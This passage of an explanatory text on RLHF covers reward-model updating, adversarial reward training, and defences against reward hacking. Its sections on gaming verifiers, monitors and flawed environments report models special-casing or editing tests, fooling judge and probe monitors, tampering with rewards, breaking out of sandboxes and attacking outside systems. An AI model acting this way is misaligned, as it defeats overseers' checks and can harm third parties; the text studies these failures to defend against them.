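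Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that their reward models predicted raters' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. This is partly because good answers are harder to tell apart, and partly because the training data contained few of them. The data came from the initial model, whose answers mostly earned low rewards (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024).

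### One round of updating

Iterated RLHF, also called online RLHF, repeats the whole procedure on fresh answers. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample answers from the current policy, and perhaps from some earlier versions too.
2. Choose which pairs of answers to label.
3. Ask people, or a judge model, to pick the better answer in each pair.
4. Retrain the reward model, usually on the old and new comparisons together.
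5. Train the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the current policy or the reference model.

In the example, raters would now see 800-word answers next to shorter ones and mostly prefer the shorter ones. The old comparisons are still useful because a simple reward model trained only on new pairs, with answers between 600 and 1,000 words long, would learn that shorter is always better and might give its highest score to a ten-word answer.

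Labels are expensive, so it matters which pairs the developer chooses to label. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey of RLHF, connect this choice to active learning and experimental design, two fields that study how to collect the most useful data. In the Bradley–Terry model, one label gives p × (1 − p) units of information about the gap between two answers' scores, where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a label on the even pair gives about five times as much information.

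However, a developer who used the reward model's own estimate of p would skip the most important pair in the example. The reward model gives the 800-word answer a 99.8% chance of winning, so the formula gives that label a value of only 0.002. Overoptimisation produces confident mistakes like this one, so some of the labelling budget should always go to the answers that the reward model scores highest. The formula also favours close pairs, on which raters tend to be least consistent.

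The two answers in a pair should also differ enough to be worth comparing. The method in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) keeps two current policies and takes one answer from each. It labels a large batch of pairs before changing either policy, because updating a language model takes a lot of computation.

The question raters answer also matters. Bai and colleagues' raters picked the *more* harmful of two answers when they tested for harmful behaviour. The model could learn what to avoid from this data, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Many early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user sounded at all unhappy. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much, so the team trained on a larger share of ordinary requests and planned to have raters choose the best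 answer instead.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week, an early example of iterated RLHF on a large language model. Each round, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the existing data and trained new models. They worried that reinforcement learning would make the answers too similar to yield useful comparisons, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

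The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on answers from the updated policies. The team took this drop as a sign that the newer answers were better and therefore harder to tell apart.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the team's updated models to models trained on the original data alone, but the updated models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter policies that differed only in their reward models' training data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 original comparisons, and the other from the same number split equally between original, best-of-n and updated-policy comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture. However, the ratings of the updated policies still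 did not match their reward models' predictions, so updating had not removed overoptimisation.

### What four rounds achieve

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared different ways of running iterated RLHF. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, which made the experiment a severe test.

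In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the reference model reached about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the reference model each round, the gold reward stayed positive in the fourth round, even at high KL. This held whether the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far, only the newest ones, or a sample from every round.

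Keeping all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage came from quantity, since the full set had grown to four times the size of the others. But using only the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so having fresh answers helped too. Combining the old reward models instead of the data gave little benefit with the smaller reward models, but came close to pooling the data with the larger ones.

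Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Restarting from the reference model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its answers had lost so much variety that further training could change little. A compromise was to start from a weighted average of the policy's parameters before and after the previous round. This gave steady improvement, but it could not recover the worst runs and fell slightly short of restarting.

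Restarting discards earlier training. After four rounds the developer has run 24,000 steps, but the final policy has had only 6,000, which limits how far it can improve. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the averaged start might catch up with more rounds or larger reward models. A developer who wants to keep the current policy should at least stop each round early, because a better reward model does not reliably undo the damage from a previous one.

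These results come from small models and, like those of Gao and colleagues, do not show what happens when the raters themselves are biased.

### Training the reward model against an attacker

Developers can also look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them. The previous sections described one-off adversarial tests. In adversarial training, developers repeat the search, adding the bad answers from each round to the reward model's training data.

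Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy with two reward models. For any answer that the target model scored above a threshold, the attacker's reward was

target's score − λ × second model's score

With λ = 2 and a threshold of zero, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of 5.5, while a good answer that scores 2 on both gives it −2. The attacker therefore learns to produce answers on which the two models disagree. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

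The team then paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

No human labels the new pairs, so the method assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold reward. Disagreement and quality had a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for extreme cases, although an unusual but excellent answer could get the wrong label. The attack also misses any error that both models share. An exploit that scores 3 on both would earn the attacker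 −3, so the attacker would learn to avoid it.

Adversarial training can make a reward model better for training policies even when the model does worse on ordinary tests. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the reward model with the most adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary held-out comparisons than the original, but policies trained with it beat those trained with the original.

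Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network to detect when a policy is exploiting it. A "Hacker" policy looks for answers that score highly, while an "Auditor" reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so both improve. A store of old exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them. In the real training run, the policy then receives

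reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

On average, the Auditor gave genuine answers a 0.89 probability of being genuine and exploits 0.21. At these probabilities, with γ = 2, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.71 for a genuine answer and to 0.04 for an exploit. The formula works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The team also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers to see how much the Auditor contributed.

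| | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Helpfulness was almost as high with the Auditor as with ordinary PPO, 78.6 against 79.2. But the method relies on the original preferences. It flags as exploits answers that score too highly and that, in the reward model's feature space, differ from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. If raters liked flattery, flattery lies in the preferred direction, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor may miss it. The Auditor also stays fixed during the real run, on the assumption that the policy will not find tricks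 that the Hacker missed. The training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

A written rubric is easier to update than a reward model, because a language model can add a criterion without retraining. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) updated rubrics this way to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations.

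Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question from the results of a web search, and these criteria applied throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 also compared the policy's latest answers and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful facts that appeared in an answer but not in the rubric. Others penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make the citations look accurate. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.

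To keep the rubrics short, the team kept only the new criteria whose scores varied most. Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 1, 1 on one criterion and 1, 1, 0, 0 on another. The standard deviations are 0 and 0.5, so the team would drop the first criterion and keep the second. This saves money, since a criterion that every answer meets gives GRPO no training signal. But it also means a penalty works only while some answers still avoid the behaviour it penalises. If all four answers copy their sources, a penalty for copying has no variance, so the team would drop it.

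Shao and colleagues found that changing the rubrics during training raised the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with keeping the initial ones. This gap was modest but widened as training continued. They also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

The method assumes that criticising an answer is easier than writing one, at least for a model that can see search results and several attempts at once. The team also tested replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points instead of 5.7, so a judge no stronger than the starting model was still useful.

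*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies the idea to a preference reward model. A language model reads the policy's answers, focusing on those that training is about to reinforce, and writes a penalty for each new kind of gaming. A judge checks later answers for these patterns. The system drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it, which keeps the list short but could allow an old trick to return. The method relies on the language model to recognise gaming, but the model may mistake a subtle factual error that earns a high score for a good answer.

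### The case against constant updating

Collecting human labels for every round is slow and expensive. At three minutes per comparison and $28 an hour, the lowest rate for Community Alignment's raters, 15,000 comparisons cost $21,000. A weekly round of that size would cost over $1 million a year. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call online human feedback usually infeasible for open-source groups with limited resources. They instead trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label new answers. This makes each round cheap, but the labelling model is fixed, so the policy can also drift away from the answers that model learned from.

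Updating the reward model also changes the objective the policy is trained on. Each new reward model has its own arbitrary zero point, so a developer cannot tell from the scores whether the policy has improved since the last update. When β is small, even a slight correction to the reward model can change the policy drastically. Wolf and colleagues note that known proofs that repeated retraining converges steadily require small changes in the reward model to have small effects on the answers, which PPO generally does not guarantee.

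A more serious problem arises when the judge and the policy share blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve these blind spots. If the judge in the length example also favours long answers, it will label the 800-word answer the winner, and every round will strengthen the reward model's error. The reward model's scores on new answers will look increasingly accurate because they match the judge's labels. Developers can detect this only with labels from a different source, such as experts who check the facts. Training on the policy's own outputs can also reinforce its habits, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

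### When a fixed reward is enough

A short training run often needs no updates to the reward model, because the policy's answers stay close to those the raters compared. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used a publicly available reward model throughout, with a penalty for length. The developers released the version from iteration 29. During the run they tracked the length of the answers and, every five steps, the reward on prompts from a separate benchmark. These checks can reveal padding or gains that fail to carry over to new prompts, but they cannot reveal the reward model's errors, because the same model scored the benchmark answers.

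Exact verifiers do not go stale in the same way, because a correct answer to a maths problem remains correct however much the policy changes. If the answer key or the tests are wrong, someone has to repair the tasks, which the next section covers.

In other cases, developers can use a small test to decide when to update. Every so often, they can take 100 pairs of answers from the current policy that the reward model scores about 2 points apart, and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. If the scores are still accurate, people will pick the higher-scoring answer 88 times, give or take 3. If they pick it only 65 times, the reward model is exaggerating the differences between the policy's answers, and developers should stop and collect new comparisons before training further. This test is a better signal than a fall in overall accuracy, which can also happen because the answers have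 become uniformly good.

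## Preventing models from gaming automatically graded tasks

A verifier can apply its check correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the check covers only part of what the developer wants. A wrong program may pass incomplete tests. The model may be able to change the grader, for example by editing the test file. The task may also have no honest solution, so that only cheating earns a reward. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues place tampering with tests and tools at the top of a four-level scale, above padding, invented reasoning and exploiting a judge's biases.

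### A function with three tests

Suppose a coding task asks for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The task shows the model three tests, which check that the function returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for 2023. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.

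A program that follows the full leap-year rule passes the tests and earns full reward. So does one that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, an honest mistake that gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, such as 1900. A third program also earns full reward by returning true for 2000 and 2024 and false for everything else. This is special-casing, which means recognising the test inputs instead of solving the problem.

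The developer now adds 100 hidden tests, which the model never sees, using years drawn at random from a span of 400.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed, on average | Chance of passing all 100 hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 99% | 47% |
| Special-casing | 3 of 3 | 76% | Almost zero |

Suppose the policy writes eight programs, of which two use special-casing, one follows the full rule and five crash. With only the visible tests, three programs pass, and GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.29. Training then reinforces each special-cased program as strongly as the one that follows the full rule, and there are twice as many of them. If a program must also pass every hidden test, only the one that follows the full rule earns a reward. Its advantage rises to +2.65, while the special-cased programs get −0.38,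 the same as the ones that crash.

The hidden tests have this effect only because a program has to pass all of them. If the reward were the share of the 103 tests passed, special-casing would score 0.77, because most years are not leap years. That is far above the group's average of 0.32, so training would still reinforce it. Random tests also often miss rare mistakes. The "divisible by 4" program passes them all nearly half the time, but a single hidden test for 1900 would always catch it.

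The risk of training the policy to cheat is highest on hard problems. If none of the eight programs follows the full rule, only those that special-case the visible tests earn a reward, so the policy can learn only to cheat. With good hidden tests, all eight programs fail, and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

### How much harm incomplete tests do

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, reinforcement learning works despite these errors, and any gaming comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies gaming.

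Experiments that support the first account often flip a verifier's results at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites one in which training tolerated up to 15% random errors with little loss. But real tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors don't average out over training. To measure the effect, Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about 3 tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the extra ones for the reward, and ran each version five times.

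On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests did 0.2 percentage points better than the model trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points. The original tests had inflated the reward by about 8 points without measurably affecting ability. The wrong programs these tests accepted already appeared in the model's answers before training, and their share did not grow. Two other small models also continued to receive rewards for wrong programs, but their error rates did not grow. At this scale, incomplete tests mostly made the training score misleading.

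*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found much more gaming on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of explaining the labels.

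To catch this, the team built a second verifier that renames the trains and cars before checking the answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The team counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary verifier but failed the second one. They tested models on 1,000 puzzles, and the table gives some of the results.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
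|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |

Together, the models took 458 shortcuts on the harder half of the puzzles and 40 on the easier half. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by naming particular cars. Models that had not been trained with verifiers took no shortcuts, though the team had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Olmo 3 was trained with verifiers and also took none, but Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took some.

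A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary score and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, there was almost no gap. The experiment used one model and one kind of puzzle, but the verifier was the only difference between the runs.

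This result may differ from Zhang's because listing names works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to use the trick on the next. On the MBPP tasks, a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually won't pass another's. In the largest category of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models and lengths of training also differed, so a model trained for longer on MBPP might still find a general trick.

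### Graders that the model can change

Coding agents can often edit all the files in a project, including the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this situation from a number game. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can change both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the team kept out of training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

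When the team trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. The team then tried a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated, though no one had asked o4-mini to cheat. The team had used a standard filter, keeping only solutions that passed the test, but this filter cannot remove solutions that pass by changing the test.

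After this fine-tuning, some models that had been honest learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of problems by the end, and its real performance got worse. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

The gaming also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Of the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model judged 3% to be gaming before any of this training and 38% after it. The model special-cased the visible tests, a tactic it had not practised in the number game. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general tendency to exploit tests.

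Storing the tests where the model cannot modify them prevents it from passing by changing them. If an agent legitimately needs to edit tests, the grader can run a separate, protected copy.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A mistake in the tests can also make a task impossible to pass with a correct program. If the tests wrongly list 1900 as a leap year, only a program that reproduces the mistake or interferes with the grading can pass.

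Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, deliberately created this situation by training Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had changed to require wrong results. The prompt contained hints about ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time after only 24 training steps.

The model also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding. In one test, for example, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for a narrow fault that spreads into general bad conduct. Models trained on a repaired version of the environment did not behave worse in these situations.

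Tasks can also become impossible by accident. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target during a security exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The model tried to leave eight times, but the exercise had no working exit. It then looked for other ways to finish and broke into a real organisation's computer, which it apparently took to be part of the exercise. No reward depended on the outcome because this was an evaluation, but a training task with the same fault would have reinforced whatever behaviour let the model finish.

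### Anthropic's account of its own training

Large developers have to find these flaws across many environments, which their teams keep changing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company fell behind.

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning when staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had begun writing these notes even when none was mentioned. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

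Anthropic had been building tools to detect test gaming since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it discovered the behaviour only late in training. By spring 2026 it was reviewing every environment automatically, but a person had to decide about each one the system flagged, and teams were producing new environments faster than the reviewers could check them. Anthropic also discovered that configuration errors had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning. Developers avoid rewarding or penalising this reasoning because that could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, making misbehaviour harder to detect.

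In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. It put them back only after repair.

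The automatic system missed some flawed environments, and others stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic was still tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning when it published the account. The 10% figure counts environments, so it does not measure how much of the training took place in flawed ones or how often the model exploited them.

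### A model trained on flawed environments

To find out what might have happened without these checks, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of its real environments. Each had either been exploited in an earlier training run or proved exploitable when the company reviewed it. The researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents at AI companies. Another language model produced the results of every action, so no real system was at risk.

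The trained model would do serious harm for a high score. In the simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning was often about the grader or the score. The starting checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before this training, never carried out an unauthorised attack in the security simulations. Several of Anthropic's public models also went through these simulations, and none misbehaved as badly.

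The trained model appeared aligned when a scenario had no obvious grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the task at hand. The problem is hard to notice because an ordinary test of a model's conduct may contain nothing that looks like a score. To detect it, a developer would have to include scenarios in which cheating would clearly increase the model's reward.

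The experiment does not establish how often a normal training run would produce such a model, because all 80 environments were known to be flawed, whereas production training mixes flawed and sound ones. Comparing the model with its starting checkpoint also cannot, by itself, separate the effect of cheating from that of extra reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's smaller experiment did compare the two effects, and its result supports the idea that cheating causes the damage. A model may also behave differently in simulated systems than in real ones.

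Anthropic hypothesises that flaws remaining in the training environments contributed to the real incidents, in which its models gained access to outside systems, but it does not consider them the sole cause. The company also credits its quality checks with making the production models safer. The experiment makes that plausible, but outsiders have only the company's account of how well the checks work.

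### Repairing tasks before training

Fixing the task is the most direct defence because it removes the incentive to cheat. A recent audit that Zhang cites found that 25–28.5% of the tasks it checked in two public coding collections accepted at least one wrong solution.

Developers can find many of these tasks before training, with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 answers to each task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts closely predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Another method is fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers to find wrong answers that they accept. For example, it considers verifiers that treat a program's printed output as proof that the program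 works.

The stricter tests also need checking. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and confirmed a real bug in only about 48% of them. A developer who adopted the extra tests without checking them might penalise some good programs.

An audit before training finds only the tricks that the untrained model already uses or that the testers think of. Developers cannot find the rest from the training log, because correct answers and wrongly accepted ones both get a reward of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of rewards gives no advantage in finding wrongly accepted answers. The developer therefore has to check a sample of the accepted answers by other means. If 5% of them are gamed, a random sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time. If 1.2% are gamed, as in the o4-mini data, the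 chance falls to 52%, and the developer needs about 250 answers to reach 95%.

The small experiments provide strong evidence that repairs work. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the model hardly ever cheated throughout reinforcement learning, even though it could still edit the test. It also solved about 78% of the problems correctly, the best result of any method they tried. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, changing the verifier prevented the shortcut from developing.

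### Checking that an honest solution exists

For a coding task, a developer can run a trusted solution through the same grader that training will use. If it fails, either the solution or the task is wrong. For an agent's task, someone also has to confirm that the websites, files and permissions it depends on are available. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for workarounds when they cannot complete a task.

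A solvable task can still be far too hard for a particular policy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. On a hard set, where the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, it learned to cheat in all ten runs. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, it learned to cheat in six of ten runs, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems give the policy more chances to earn a reward honestly before it discovers how to cheat.

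Developers could also let the model report that a task is broken, but they should reward the report only when it is true. If every report earned 0.3, the model would score higher by reporting any problem that it solves less than 30% of the time, even if the problem wasn't broken.

### Monitoring the model's answers

A monitor checks for cheating during training so that the developer can reduce the reward or discard the answer. It works best when cheating leaves definite evidence. In the number game, the model could cheat only by changing a file, and comparing the files before and after would reveal the change. Khalifa and colleagues tested three penalties, ranging from 0.25 to 0.75, which they subtracted from the reward for such answers. All three brought cheating below 20% of answers while honest performance kept improving, and the larger penalties worked better. With a penalty of 0.75,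 a successful cheat still earns 0.25, but an honest attempt earns more on average if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

Most cheating is harder to define, so to detect it developers use a language model as a judge, or a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activity as input. When Wong and colleagues penalised every answer that such a monitor flagged, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs. It learned to write answers that the judge misclassified, or its internal activity changed until the probe no longer detected the cheating.

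The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than its accuracy before training. The team simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start, because the policy could not learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% monitor, an undetected cheat earned 3.5 points and a detected one 0.5, so cheating averaged 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, even with some false alarms.

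Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating, but heavy ones made reward depend mainly on satisfying the monitor. In the harshest set-up, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave only incorrect answers. With probes, discarding the flagged answers worked better than penalising them, because the policy then gained nothing by changing its internal activity, though it could still cheat in ways the probe had never recognised. With judges, discarding had no advantage over a penalty.

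Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had seemed about equally good beforehand. Using several judges does not fully prevent this loss. After the policy learned to mislead one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, more sensitive monitors and either stronger judges or discarding. On medical questions, where the flawed reward favoured agreeing with the patient, this lowered sycophancy by 22–23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. When the model wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts, using a judge reduced the fabrication by 86 points, while using a probe reduced it by only 9. No method removed all the cheating without lowering performance somewhat, and the results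 come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning.

At a large company, the volume of material alone makes searching difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security evaluations for unauthorised access and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Such a search can identify environments that need repair, but by then a model may already have trained on them.

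### Limiting what a model learns from cheating

Some flaws will escape every check, so developers also try to stop cheating on one task from affecting a model's behaviour elsewhere. One approach is to add environments that train aligned behaviour directly. Anthropic reports evidence that these can substantially reduce both reward hacking and the pursuit of reward in general. The approach is promising, but it is hard to compare with the other defences because Anthropic's August account gives no figures and nobody else has confirmed the result.

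Inoculation prompting has more public evidence. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as telling the model to write code that only passes the given tests. The developer leaves this instruction out in normal use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments that fine-tuned models on flawed examples. With the instruction, the models learned less of the bad behaviour and nearly as much of the useful skill, probably because a model that already cheats when told to has little left to learn from examples of cheating. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning also tended to work better.

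The method requires developers to know in advance which behaviour to name. In some of the experiments, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

Unlike those experiments, Jose and Stastny's used reinforcement learning. They told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat on the impossible coding problems, but it scored about the same for general misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. This agrees with an earlier result by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit with different models, so the protection may depend on the model or the set-up.

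The inoculation wording may have to be present while the model trains. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the same idea beforehand, with about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful. The model seemed to accept this when they questioned it, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models that had learned to cheat without any inoculation (0.25 to 0.36).

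Khalifa and colleagues compared inoculation with other defences in the number game. Inoculation almost eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Forbidding the model to change the tests was worse. The stricter of two such warnings stopped the cheating, but the model no longer solved any problems honestly. The file-based penalty and the removal of cheating examples both preserved more of the model's ability than inoculation did. Inoculation therefore makes most sense when a developer knows of a loophole but can neither fix it nor reliably detect its use.

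## Keeping variety in the model's answers

Training can narrow a model's answers even without reward hacking. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model tells each half the time. Because of noise in its training data, the reward model scores one joke 0.2 points higher. At β = 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies that joke's odds by exp(0.2/0.05) = e⁴, or about 55, so the policy tells it 98% of the time.

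The KL penalty does little to stop this, because dropping an answer increases the penalty only slightly. Telling only one of the two jokes moves the policy log 2 = 0.69 nats from the reference model, which at β = 0.05 reduces the reward by 0.035 points. So when many good answers have slightly different scores, the policy concentrates on a few of them. In the extreme case, which researchers call mode collapse, the model gives its most likely answer, or minor variations on it, nearly every time.

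### Kinds of variety and how to measure them

Variety within a prompt is how much the answers differ when people ask the same question repeatedly. A novelist who wants ten plot ideas needs it. Variety across prompts is how much the answers to different questions differ in style and structure. A model loses it when it gives every essay the same shape or mentions goblins in unrelated answers. Variety across models is how much one developer's model differs from another's. It matters to anyone who asks two chatbots for independent opinions.

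Some measures count distinct words and phrases. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculate the cosine similarity of two answers. This is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. If someone has sorted the answers into groups by idea, and p is each group's share, one can also calculate

entropy = −(sum of p × log p)

effective number of ideas = exp(entropy)

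Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. If one idea accounts for 85% of the answers and the other three account for 5% each, the effective number is 1.8. In the joke example, training lowers the effective number from 2 to 1.09. The measures can give different results, because answers can differ in wording but express the same idea.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

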